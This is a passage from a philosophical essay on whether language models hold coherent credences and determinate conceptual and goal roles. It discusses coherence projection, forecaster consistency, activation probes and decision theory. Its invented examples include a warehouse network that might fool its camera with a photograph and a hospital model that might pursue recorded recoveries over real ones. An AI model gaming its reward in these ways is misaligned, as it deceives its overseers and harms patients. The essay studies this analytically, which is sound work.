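*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which a distance measure always picks out a single nearest coherent set of beliefs. Total absolute change does not guarantee a single nearest set. Least squares and log-odds averaging both do, but they give different results.

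Whether two concepts have the same role can depend on the method used to make the credences coherent. Suppose a network is asked about a parcel on the condition that the warehouse lights are off. It gives 0.7 to G (the parcel is at the bay) and 0.6 to its negation, and it gives 0.55 to S (the camera shows the parcel there) and 0.45 to its negation. The least-squares method gives G and S the same conditional credence, 0.55. Rescaling gives G 0.538 and S 0.55, so their roles differ.

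The recovered credence also depends on which questions the experimenter asks. If the experimenter asks about A in two wordings and gets 0.7 both times, least squares averages three estimates and gives 0.6 instead of 0.55, even though the network hasn't changed.

### Why projection improves accuracy

By Joyce's theorem, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with a better Brier score whatever happens. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove the same for every continuous proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if a forecaster minimises their expected penalty only by announcing their actual credence. The Brier score is proper, but absolute error is not, because someone with a credence of 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 from announcing 0.6 and only 0.47 from announcing 0.65.

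For the Brier score, the proof is a piece of geometry. Treat a set of n probabilities as a point in n-dimensional space, and each possible outcome as a point whose coordinates are 0 or 1. The coherent sets are the weighted averages of the outcome points, so they form a convex shape. Let x be an incoherent point, π the nearest coherent point to it, and w any outcome. The angle at π between the lines to x and to w is at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a small step from π towards w would bring us closer to x. Hence

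|w − π|² ≤ |w − x|² − |x − π|²

and the squared distance from w is the Brier score. In the example, projection lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.405 if A is true and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is false. Both improvements equal 0.045, the squared distance between the old pair and the new one. For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a quantity called a Bregman divergence, which obeys a similar inequality.

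The theorem doesn't show that the projected credences are what the model really thought, because it holds whatever produced the original numbers. If 0.7 and 0.6 had come from rolling dice, projection would improve their score by the same amount. Accuracy also doesn't single out one coherent pair, and a network can't hold all the candidates at once. Any P(A) between about 0.526 and 0.570 has a better Brier score than the original answers in both outcomes, and the logarithmic scoring rule has a different projection from the Brier score.

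Projecting a language model's credences in everything it might say is also impractical. Dragonevskiy notes that checking whether a large set of credences is fully coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. However, Dragonevskiy proves that if the credences violate a looser set of constraints, such as those for negations alone, projecting onto those constraints still improves the Brier score in every outcome.

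### Repairing a forecaster

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that forecasters that came closer to satisfying P(A) × P(C|A) = P(A and C) tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. This gives reason to hope that repairing incoherent credences would help in practice.

ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates logically related questions, such as its negation, and asks a base model all of them. It then computes the coherent answers that would earn the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the new answer to the original question. The bets use a logarithmic scoring rule, so if the model gave a probability of 0.7 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, the coherent answers would be 0.555 and 0.445.

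The repaired forecasts can still be incoherent, because each repair starts from a different set of answers. Suppose the base model gives a claim 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The repaired forecast is about 0.55 for the claim and about 0.65 for the first paraphrase. Paleka and colleagues therefore also applied the repair up to four times in a row. With GPT-4o mini as the base model, this made forecasts more consistent on the checks it targeted, most of all on negation. Repairing for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement on other checks or in forecast accuracy.

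This is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees a better total score over all the related questions but not a better score on the original one. If A is true, moving P(A) from 0.7 to 0.55 makes that answer worse, but the answer about "not A" improves by more.

The result counts slightly against the idea that the model's answers are noisy reports of one coherent credence function. If the errors in the answers about A and "not A" were independent, combining the answers would cancel part of the error and should make the forecasts more accurate. The gain may have been too small to detect in these preliminary experiments, or the errors may not have been independent.

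### Coherent probabilities in the activations

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for coherence inside the network. They wrote 1,728 questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, and paired each with its complement, in this case the probability of rolling any other number. For every question, they recorded Gemma-2-9b-instruct's final-layer activations at the last token.

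They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs the input from the compressed version. Theirs compressed the activations for each question into ten numbers. In a second training step, they reversed the sign of the first number, z, kept the other nine, and trained the autoencoder to produce the activations for the complementary question. The training used neither the correct probabilities nor the model's stated ones. Log-odds also change sign when p becomes 1 − p, so Zhu and colleagues read z as log-odds. Apart from a scaling constant, the recovered probability is

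p = e^z / (1 + e^z)

They tested the method on 480 questions about combinations of dice that were not in the training set. In the table, incoherence is the average distance between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities in a pair.

| Source of the probabilities | Incoherence | Correlation with correct values | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, then rescaled to a total of 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
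| Recovered from activations | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-reversal step | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on correct values | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones, but no more accurate. With Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, incoherence fell from 0.24 to 0.07, again without a gain in accuracy. Rescaling the stated answers, which doesn't require activations, made them at least as coherent as the recovered ones. Least squares would have done better still. The correct probabilities are coherent, so the inequality above applies to them as well as to outcomes. It implies that averaging the two estimates in each pair would have reduced the mean squared error of Gemma's stated answers to at most about 0.088. When both questions were in one prompt and Gemma could reason before answering, its incoherence was effectively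 zero and its error was 0.07.

Some of the coherence in the recovered probabilities comes from the experimenters' formula, which turns z and −z into probabilities that add up to 1. But the encoder processes each question separately, and the formula doesn't make it give opposite numbers to a question and its complement. The encoder nearly did so for unfamiliar combinations of dice, which is a finding about the activations.

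The activations must therefore contain some feature that reverses between a question and its complement. This could be a probability, but the number the model is about to write also reverses. The recovered probabilities had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated ones, so z may mostly be a smoother version of the upcoming answer. The best evidence against this comes from layer 37, four layers before the last. On the training questions, the probabilities recovered there correlated more strongly with the correct values (0.89) than with the stated ones (0.80), so the network may have information at that layer that is missing from its answers.

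The constraint also allows both a probability and its opposite, since −z satisfies it whenever z does. At layer 25 and the earlier layers tested, the recovered pairs still added up to nearly 1, but their correlation with the correct values was negative (−0.76 at layer 25), so likely events tended to get low probabilities. The autoencoder may have learned the opposite sign at those layers. If so, someone has to compare the results with the correct values to know whether to flip them.

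This concerns only the rule for an event and its complement. Zhu and colleagues suggest extending the method to the rule connecting conjunctions with conditional probabilities, which Field's theory would need.

### An intervention that would decide

Zhu and colleagues also leave for later the best test of whether the network uses what they found, which is to edit the activations and see how the answers change. Editing the activations at the end of "Is the parcel at the bay?" may affect only the next word, so it is better to edit them in text that comes before any question, such as a description of the morning's deliveries. The experimenter can then run copies of the network from that point and ask each a different question.

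Suppose the edit should raise the credence that the parcel is at the bay from 0.5 to 0.8. If the network uses one coherent credence, a copy asked whether the parcel is at the bay should give a probability near 0.8, and a copy asked whether it is elsewhere should give one near 0.2. A copy that controls the robot should become more likely to send the robot to the bay. The stated probabilities may be distorted, but a single distortion should explain them all. Random edits of the same size should not produce these changes together.

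If editing the state changes only one answer, the probe has found something specific to that answer, and the coherence came from the constraint. If no answer changes, the network may still encode the credence without using it. Balcells and colleagues inserted belief states into language models and found that the next letter changed as it should, but testing coherence requires asking several different questions about the same edited state.

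### Credences inferred from choices

Decision theorists have an older method that needs no access to an agent's internal states. A representation theorem states that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if they fit some objective, such as maximising expected utility for some credences and some utilities, where an outcome's utility is how much the agent values it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to test language models with three such theorems. One is the familiar theorem that credences are coherent if and only if they avoid Dutch books. Another, by Sydney Afriat, concerns utilities alone. The third, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, lets us infer both credences and utilities from purchases, so the model never has to state a probability.

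Suppose a model can buy "bay" slips, which pay one euro if the parcel is at the bay, and "elsewhere" slips, which pay one euro if it is not. Assume that each extra euro is worth no more to the model than the one before. When bay slips are priced at 0.60 euros and elsewhere slips at 0.40, the model buys more bay slips than elsewhere slips. This makes sense only if its odds on the bay are at least 0.60/0.40, which means a credence of at least 0.6. When both prices change to 0.50, the model buys more elsewhere slips than bay slips, which requires a credence in the bay of at most 0.5, so no single credence fits both purchases.

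Echenique and Saito's axiom excludes conflicts of this kind among any number of purchases and outcomes. It requires the product of the price ratios in any suitably balanced set of comparisons to be at most 1. Here the product is (0.60/0.40) × (0.50/0.50) = 1.5, which violates the axiom. If the second pair of prices had been 0.70 for the bay and 0.30 for elsewhere, the product would have been about 0.64. The purchases would then have been consistent, but would have shown only that the credence lay between 0.6 and 0.7.

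Because the axiom is necessary and sufficient, a model that satisfies it will pass any other test of the same standard on the same purchases. Andrews stresses that this establishes little, since both the credences and the utilities could be terrible. Andrews also recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each set of questions, because it isn't clear that credences should agree across roles. That is fair to the model, but passing would then support a separate credence function for each role rather than a single one for the network.

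Andrews found no tests of this theorem on language models. GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on the index associated with Afriat's theorem, but only in choices between two goods, and those choices don't measure credences. Andrews also cites a study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. This is a problem for inferring the credences behind a network's actions from its stated probabilities, though the decisions might still fit other credences that the models did not state.

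### Rival functions for the same choices

Even perfectly consistent choices would not prove that an agent has coherent credences. Zynda (2000) argues in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that violate the probability axioms, unless we assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Suppose an agent's choices maximise expected utility with credences P. We can also describe the agent as having degrees of belief b(A) = P(A)² and weighting each outcome's utility by the square root of b. Both descriptions imply the same choices. But if P gives 0.5 to both A and "not A", b gives 0.25 to each, so the two degrees of belief add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

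Zynda concludes that representation theorems support coherent credences only if we stop treating numerical credences as real states or have other reasons, such as simplicity, to prefer P. *Realism and representations in decision theory* asks whether P and its rivals are different psychological theories or just different notations, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Field's definition depends only on equality, so for that definition b is in effect just a different notation. Zynda's objection is more damaging to the demand for coherence, since whether the agent obeys the axioms depends on which description we choose. Zhu and colleagues faced a similar choice inside the network. The numbers z and −z add to 0, and they became coherent probabilities only after the experimenters applied a formula.

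Purchases also don't reveal an agent's credences if it values money differently in different circumstances. A model that buys many slips that pay out if the parcel is missing might think the parcel is probably missing, or it might expect to need the money more in that case. Standard expected utility theory rules out the second explanation. Andrews notes that a more general theorem by Echenique and Saito allows it, but then one can double the relative weight of a circumstance, halve the utilities in it, and predict the same purchases.

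In the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which gives desirabilities to the same propositions that have credences, preferences usually leave the probabilities open even if we insist on coherence. Set the desirability of a logical truth to 0. If credences P and desirabilities U fit an agent's preferences, so do

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = U(A) / (1 + cU(A))

for any constant c that keeps 1 + cU(A) above zero for every proposition. Only if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit does this force c to be 0 and make P unique.

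Suppose the warehouse network has a credence of 0.5 in G, and that G has a desirability of 1, "not G" has a desirability of −1, and all other propositions fall in between. If c is 0.5, the credence in G becomes 0.75, and the desirabilities of G and "not G" become 2/3 and −2. The network still ranks all propositions as before. Varying c between −1 and 1 can give G any credence strictly between 0 and 1.

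A comparison on a single condition can therefore change with c. For example, if the network also has a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads, and is indifferent to how it lands, that credence stays at 0.5 while the credence in G rises to 0.75. But whether G and S have the same role across all conditions of positive probability does not depend on c. Since 1 + cU(A) is never zero, P and P′ give zero probability to the same propositions, and the two checks for sameness, P(S|G) = 1 and P(G|S) = 1, require only that "G and not S" and "S and not G" have zero probability. So the network's preferences could determine whether G and S have exactly the same role on those conditions, even though they do not determine its credence in either.

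## When two conceptual roles are close enough to count as the same

For A and B to have the same role, Field's definition requires P(A|C) and P(B|C) to be exactly equal for every C, which is unlikely in any real network. Even the most coherent model that Andrews and Sarkar tested was on average about 0.002 away from the nearest coherent probabilities, so two sentences that should count as having the same role could easily get slightly different numbers. The obvious fix is to choose a tolerance t and count A and B as having nearly the same role if P(A|C) and P(B|C) never differ by more than t.

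### Which conditions to compare

For a coherent thinker, this repair changes nothing, because the largest gap between the credences in A and B, over all conditions of positive probability, is always 0 or 1. Any tolerance below 1 therefore accepts the same pairs as exact equality. If "A and not-B" has positive probability, it is one of the conditions, and on that condition A has a credence of 1 and B a credence of 0. The same holds for "B and not-A", with the credences swapped. If neither has positive probability, the gap is 0 on every condition of positive probability.

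A tolerance makes a difference only if it applies to an average gap or to a limited list of conditions. Suppose the warehouse network divides the possibilities into three, where G again means that the parcel is at the bay and S means that the camera shows it there.

| Condition | Probability | Credence in G | Credence in S | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera works and has a clear view | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
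| The camera is broken | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A photograph of a parcel hides an empty bay | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The plain average of the gaps is 0.63. Weighting each gap by the probability of its condition gives 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1, or 0.046. With a tolerance of 0.05, G and S would count as the same concept under the weighted average, even though the gap given the photograph is 1. For a coherent thinker, the weighted average cannot exceed the probability that exactly one of the two sentences is true, so concepts that differ only in rare circumstances will always count as the same.

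The plain average depends on how many irrelevant conditions the experimenter includes. Without any condition, the network's credences in G and S are 0.891 and 0.865, a gap of 0.026. Adding a hundred conditions that make no difference to either sentence, such as the day of the week, would lower the plain average from 0.63 to about 0.04.

A short list of conditions avoids both problems, but the result then depends largely on which conditions are chosen. G and S have the same role if the list contains only the top row of the table, and different roles if it contains any other row. A sensible rule would be to include the conditions under which a difference between G and S would change what the network does. Whether G and S have the same role would then depend on the decisions the network might face.

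### Chains of small differences

Closeness on a selected list of conditions is not transitive. Let T be "the scanner has logged the parcel as delivered", and suppose that, given that the lights are off, the network's credence is 0.50 in G, 0.54 in S and 0.58 in T. If the three credences match under every other listed condition and the tolerance is 0.05, G is close to S and S is close to T, but G is not close to T because they differ by 0.08.

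Exact sameness of role is transitive, so we can use it to sort sentences into groups and treat each group as expressing one concept. Closeness doesn't produce such groups because it isn't transitive. We could put every chain of close sentences into one group, but a chain of 21 sentences, each with a credence 0.05 higher than the last, can run from 0 to 1. Rounding the credences restores transitivity but makes the boundaries between groups arbitrary. If we round down to the nearest tenth, 0.499 and 0.501 fall into different groups, while 0.501 and 0.599 share one.

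We can still ask whether G is close to S, because that question involves only two sentences. Chains become a problem when we compare many sentences, or many stages of one network's training.

### Errors on rare conditions

A fixed tolerance is much harder to satisfy on some conditions than on others. The following calculation does not come from the literature, but it needs only the division rule. Suppose that a network's numbers for P(A and C) and P(C) may each be wrong by up to e. The conditional credence we calculate from them can then lie anywhere between

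(P(A and C) − e) / (P(C) + e) and (P(A and C) + e) / (P(C) − e)

If the true conditional credence is x, the upper end of the range exceeds x by e(1 + x)/(P(C) − e). Since x is at most 1, the error is at most 2e/(P(C) − e), or about 2e/P(C) when e is much smaller than P(C). The table shows the range for e = 0.01 and a true conditional credence of 0.5.

| Probability of C | Possible values of the calculated credence |
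|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 to 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.875 |
| 0.01 | 0 to 1 |

The same errors can make two sentences with identical roles look different. If the estimate for "A and C" is too high by e, and the estimates for "B and C" and C are both too low by e, the credences in A given C and B given C will show a false gap of 2e/(P(C) − e). With e = 0.01 and P(C) = 0.05, that gap is 0.5. Keeping false gaps within a tolerance t requires P(C) to be at least about 2e/t. Even if e were only 0.002, a tolerance of 0.05 would be unreliable for conditions with a probability below about 0.08, including both the broken camera and the photograph.

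An experimenter can avoid the division by asking for the credence on a supposition, but rare conditions are also harder to learn about. Suppose a network learned only from the frequencies in 10,000 mornings. If a condition held on half of them, the network has 5,000 cases from which to estimate a probability, and for a probability of 0.5 the standard error is about 0.007. If the condition held on only ten mornings, the standard error is about 0.16. A network can do better by applying what it has learned about photographs in general, but its credence then depends on how it generalises.

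Near-certainty similarly fails to guarantee close agreement on improbable conditions. For a coherent network, P(S|G) = P(G|S) = 1 guarantees that G and S agree on every condition of positive probability. If the two values are only at least 1 − d, then "G and not-S" and "S and not-G" each have a probability of at most d, so the gap between P(G|C) and P(S|C) is at most d/P(C) for a condition C. With d = 0.01, the gap cannot exceed 0.02 when P(C) is 0.5, but it can reach 0.2 when P(C) is 0.05 and 1 when P(C) is 0.01.

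### What similarity leaves out

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) object to any theory that replaces sameness of meaning with similarity. If two things are merely similar, they are similar in some respect, and which respect it is can matter. Imitation diamonds resemble real ones, but people who want diamonds don't want imitations.

Explanations of action depend on whether two concepts count as the same. An agent who wants P, and believes that P will not happen unless Q does, will try to bring about Q if it can. This explanation works only if the agent wants the very thing its belief is about. If the network believes that S requires a photograph, it has a reason to hang one if it wants S, but that belief gives it no such reason if it wants G, however similar its concepts of G and S are.

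Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity is not preserved when concepts combine. G and S are an example. "The parcel is at the bay and the camera does not show it there" describes an ordinary fault, but replacing G with S makes it a contradiction.

These objections seem right, but tolerances are still useful. While the camera is working and has a clear view, explanations in terms of G and S predict the same behaviour, so substituting one for the other does no harm. A tolerance is safe to use only for explanations that stay within the conditions it covers.

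A separate objection, from Fodor and Lepore, is that a similarity measure defined on shared dimensions is undefined when one thinker lacks a dimension. Suppose one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The measure can't determine how much this difference reduces the similarity between their concepts of Nebraska. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) quotes a related dilemma from Fodor. We might say that two people have similar concepts of George Washington because they share many beliefs about him. If those beliefs are the same, this explanation still relies on identity of content. If they are only similar, it explains similarity of content by similarity of content.

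This dilemma arises when we compare two networks, or one network before and after training, but not when we compare G with S inside one network, because there a single function gives both credences on the same conditions.

### Matching concepts by their distances

The philosopher Paul Churchland identifies a concept with a position in the space of a network's possible activations, so that similar concepts lie close together. To compare networks with different numbers of units, he uses a method from *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) that doesn't require knowing what any single unit represents. The method presents the same inputs to both networks, measures the distance between every pair of activation patterns within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances.

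Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Correlations between networks given the samples in the same format were above 0.87, despite different random starting weights. For three of the four formats, correlations between formats were also above 0.8. In another experiment, correlations between networks with three to ten hidden units averaged about 0.93 when the networks shared a format. Correlations between networks with two very different formats were only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute mainly to shorter training.

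Fodor and Lepore reply that Churchland has confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of an activation space are neurons, while the dimensions of a space of meanings are properties, such as being animate. Churchland therefore needs a further argument to show that similar arrangements of activations have similar contents. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* also argues that the colour experiments cannot solve the problem of different background beliefs. The networks all learned the same five categories from the same samples, so none lacked information that another had, in the way that one person may be ignorant of Guadalajara.

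The correlation can also hide the rare differences that matter here. With 627 samples there are 196,251 pairwise distances, and each sample affects only 626 of them, about 0.3%, so a network could put one sample in entirely the wrong place with little effect on the correlation. High correlation is also not transitive. If one network has a correlation of 0.87 with each of two others, the correlation between those two could be as low as 0.51.

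Laakso and Cottrell use the shared inputs to decide which activations to compare. Goldstone and Rogosky tried to match concepts across two systems without shared inputs. Their algorithm, ABSURDIST, receives only the distances between concepts within each system. It begins with a tentative link between every concept in one system and every concept in the other. It strengthens a link when the two concepts have similar distances to other concepts that are already strongly linked, and weakens links that compete with each other.

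Goldstone and Rogosky tested the algorithm by placing points at random, copying them and adding noise to the copies. With 0.3% noise, it matched every point correctly less than half the time for systems of three points, but 74% of the time for five and 92% for fifteen. Larger systems were easier to match because each point had more relations to identify it. The algorithm is a good answer to Fodor's dilemma because it finds all the matches together and needs none in advance. Goldstone and Rogosky call the result correspondence, which is weaker than identity but stronger than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may resemble Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond if John's concept of a crocodile fits hers better.

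The noise in these tests was very small, however. At 0.6% noise, the algorithm matched all fifteen points only 17% of the time, and two people's beliefs surely differ by more than 0.6%. A correct match also existed in every test because the experimenters had copied one system from the other. Relations alone can't always identify a concept. If a thinker's credences treat the heads and tails of a fair coin alike, the pattern doesn't determine which one corresponds to another thinker's "heads".

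Neuroscientists now compare brains and models much as Laakso and Cottrell compared networks. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) addresses the difficulty of pairing each unit of a model with a channel of brain data by comparing distances instead. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes a literature with many competing measures and no settled account of what makes two neural systems alike. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that representational similarity analysis has produced contradictory findings, and show how these could arise from mistaken inferences about mechanism. A simpler limitation for Field's purposes is that two networks could arrange their activations identically and still have different credences, if their later layers use the activations differently.

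### One thinker or several

Checkpoints are copies of a network saved at different stages of training, so their weights differ. Two conversations with the same checkpoint share weights but differ in the text before the question. In both cases, an experimenter can match sentences by their wording, as long as words such as "you" still refer to the same thing.

Two checkpoints can count as one thinker even when their credences differ widely, because learning can change a credence a great deal without changing any concept. For continuity of concepts, the network should preserve the pattern of which sentences agree in credence, as a thinker who conditionalises does. Suppose that on some condition the credences in G and S both rise from 0.5 to 0.9 between two checkpoints. G and S still agree, so this large change preserves the pattern. A much smaller change, from 0.50 each to 0.52 and 0.46, breaks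 it because G and S no longer agree.

Even that pattern can change by small steps. If the gap between G and S on one condition grows by 0.0005 at each of 1,000 checkpoints, it ends at 0.5, although no two neighbouring checkpoints differ noticeably. We can avoid this problem by comparing every checkpoint with a fixed one, such as the released version. The result then depends on which version we choose, which is reasonable if we want to know about that version's concepts.

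Goldstone and Rogosky consider it devastating for a theory of concepts if it implies that even a single person cannot have the same concept at two different times, so a theory must tolerate some change. A person can normally remember earlier conclusions, but two separate conversations with a language model usually have no such connection. They are less like one person on two days than like two duplicates of a person who have since read different things. The duplicates begin with the same narrow roles. Whether those roles stay the same depends on whether each copy treats what it reads as evidence, regardless of whether we count the copies as one thinker or two.

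It isn't clear how an incoherent thinker should learn from evidence. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that conditionalising is not defined for incoherent starting credences. They extend an argument for conditionalising, based on bets made before and after the evidence arrives, to get a standard for update plans that also covers incoherent agents.

The problem has practical consequences because ordinary Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent more or less coherent depending on what it learns, as Babic (2021) argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.05 in C and credences of 0.03 in both "A and C" and "not-A and C". The last two add up to 0.06 when they should add up to 0.05, so each credence is about 0.003 from the nearest coherent value. If the agent learns C and divides by its credence in C, its credences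 in A and not-A both become 0.6, which is 0.1 from the nearest coherent value of 0.5. Suppose also that its credence in not-C is 0.95, split equally between A and not-A. If it learns not-C instead, both credences become 0.5, which is coherent. The same initial incoherence therefore grows about thirtyfold if the agent learns the unlikely proposition and disappears if it learns the likely one.

### The comparison with people

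The best defence of networks against the charge of incoherence is that people are incoherent too, and we don't conclude that they lack concepts.

The argument succeeds against the claim that violating the axioms by itself deprives a network of conceptual roles. But it assumes that Field's theory is true of people. A critic could reply that if people have concepts without coherent credences, perhaps concepts don't consist of credences. A network might then still have concepts, but Field's theory would not explain what they are.

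A defender of Field therefore has to say how much incoherence is compatible with having a conceptual role, and that requires a way to measure incoherence. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares three approaches: finding coherent subsets of an agent's credences, calculating the agent's losses from Dutch books relative to the size of the bets, and measuring the distance to the closest coherent function. She favours one Dutch book measure together with a corresponding distance. But an overall measure can't show where the incoherence is. Two networks might be equally far from coherence even if one has inconsistent credences about the weather and the other about G and S.

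Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that thinkers who cannot be coherent should still approximate coherence. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* summarises the book's central result: some way of moving incoherent credences towards coherence always makes them more accurate and less open to Dutch books. Konek argues that Staffel's strategy needs a small change. Even if it works as it stands, it concerns how well credences represent the world and guide action, and gives no reason to expect that two sentences with different roles will still have different roles after the move.

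It also matters whether people and networks make the same kinds of errors. Ku and colleagues report that both are more likely to judge an argument valid if they agree with its conclusion. They also describe a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text. GPT-4 is an old model, but an error of this kind would be a problem for Field's definition if it exceeded the tolerance. A network could give G and S different credences merely because one is a more familiar phrase.

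People can also use information that narrow role excludes. Two people who doubt that they mean the same thing by "parcel" can point at one. In Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations, combining information from outside the two systems with the relations inside each one matched concepts better than using either alone. Human communication may therefore tolerate more internal incoherence than a theory of narrow role can.

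*Settling the Unsettled* explains Staffel's distinction between goods that increase as one gets closer to an ideal and winner-take-all goods, such as a dream job, where the second-best candidate gets nothing. Sameness of role is partly of each kind. When a condition is common, halving the error e roughly halves the false gaps between sentences. But the photograph has a probability of only 0.01, so after e is reduced from 0.1 to 0.02, the credence calculated conditional on it could still be anything from 0 to 1. The range begins to narrow only when e falls below 0.01, and at 0.002 it still runs from 0.25 to 0.875 if the true value is 0.5. People's credences on such conditions may be no better, but that would only show that human concepts are indeterminate there too.

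## Whether a goal concept keeps a determinate narrow role

A network's credences in G and S can be coherent without determining which of them it wants. Field's definition covers only belief, so extending it to goals means adding a measure of how much the network wants each proposition to be true. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory suits this purpose because it connects the desirabilities of propositions with conditional credences.

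### Jeffrey's formula

Suppose that A could be true in several ways, A₁, A₂ and so on, which exclude each other and leave nothing out. In Jeffrey's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, the desirability of A is the average desirability of these ways, weighted by their probabilities given A:

Des(A) = Des(A₁) × P(A₁|A) + Des(A₂) × P(A₂|A) + …

An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, so the formula applies to acts too. Each way A could be true has a desirability that depends on the more specific ways it could be true, so none of them has to be a final outcome.

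If the warehouse network assigns its goal a desirability of 1 and everything that excludes the goal a desirability of 0, the desirability of an act is the network's credence in the goal given that act.

| Act | Credence in G given the act | Credence in S given the act |
|---|---|---|
| Take the parcel up the ramp | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Take the parcel up in the lift | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hang a photograph in front of the camera | 0 | 1 |

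The network should use the ramp if its goal is G and hang the photograph if its goal is S. If rain makes the ramp slippery, so that the credence in G given the ramp falls to 0.5, a network with goal G should use the lift instead, although its goal hasn't changed. A change in credence can also hide the difference between the goals. If the network's credence on a dry day that a photograph would fool the camera were only 0.1, it should use the ramp with either goal, and nobody could tell from its choice which goal it had.

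The formula also shows how incoherent credences affect a goal. Suppose a network gives success a credence of 0.7 and failure 0.6 if it takes the east aisle, and 0.8 and 0.2 if it takes the west aisle. With success worth 1 and failure 0, the east aisle has a desirability of 0.7 and the west aisle 0.8. Adding 1 to the values of both success and failure should make no difference, since success is still better by the same amount. But the east aisle now gets 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.0 and the west aisle 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the recommendation switches from west to east. This reversal cannot happen in a coherent network, because its credences in success and failure add up to 1 for every act.

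Coherence also extends Field's test of sameness to goals. If P(S|G) = P(G|S) = 1, then

Des(G) = Des(G and S) × 1 + Des(G and not-S) × 0 = Des(G and S)

and the same steps give Des(S) = Des(G and S). A coherent network that is certain of each given the other therefore cannot want G more than S. Desirabilities matter for telling the two goals apart only when the credences already distinguish them.

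### A hospital system with two possible goals

In an invented example, a hospital uses a learned model to decide which patients need more treatment. In training, the model received a reward whenever a patient's file recorded a recovery. Its goal might be for patients to recover or for their files to record them as recovered. Staff enter every recovery promptly, so the two goals differ only in case C, where the file records the patient as recovered but the patient is still ill. The model gives C a probability of 0.02.

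For a patient in this position, the model can order a recall or do nothing. Let A be "the patient will get well without more treatment". If the goal is recovery, doing nothing has desirability 1 when A is true and 0 when A is false, so Jeffrey's formula gives it desirability P(A|C). A recall would cure the patient but take a bed from somebody else, so its desirability is 0.7. If the goal is the record, doing nothing has desirability 1 whatever happens to the patient, and a recall is worse because it reopens the file.

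Suppose the true conditional credence P(A|C) is 0.5. The goal of recovery then recommends a recall. But suppose also that we have to calculate this credence from the model's numbers for "A and C" (0.01) and C (0.02), and that each may be wrong by up to 0.005. The result can lie anywhere between

(0.01 − 0.005) / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.2 and (0.01 + 0.005) / (0.02 − 0.005) = 1

A model that wants recovery would order a recall at 0.2 but do nothing at 0.9, where a model that wants a good record would also do nothing. So a model that ignores these patients might want only good records, or it might want the patients to recover and think they probably will. Asking about "C and not-A" as well would help a little. If the model gives that 0.01, with the same possible error, the range narrows to between 0.25 and 0.75, which still includes values on both sides of 0.7.

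The same errors are harmless when a credence is conditional on something common. If half of all patients are ill and have files that record it, the errors could move a true conditional credence of 0.5 only to between about 0.49 and 0.52. Treatment best serves the goal of recovery at every value in that range.

A wide range can have two explanations, and only the second makes the role indeterminate. The model may have a settled credence of 0.5 that the readout captures poorly, in which case its goal has a determinate role that we have failed to measure. Or the model may have no credences beyond its slightly conflicting dispositions to answer and act. Many coherent functions would then describe it equally well, and nothing about the model would determine whether P(A|C) is 0.3 or 0.9.

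### The argument from incoherence

The case for indeterminacy can now be set out in full:

1. Conditional credences and desirabilities fix the narrow role of a goal concept.
2. They fix a determinate role only if they come from one coherent function.
3. Learned models have no such function.
4. Therefore, the goal concepts of learned models have no determinate narrow role.

Here "one coherent function" means a single credence function together with desirabilities that obey Jeffrey's formula. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject or weaken a premise.

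### Do credences and desirabilities guide what a model does?

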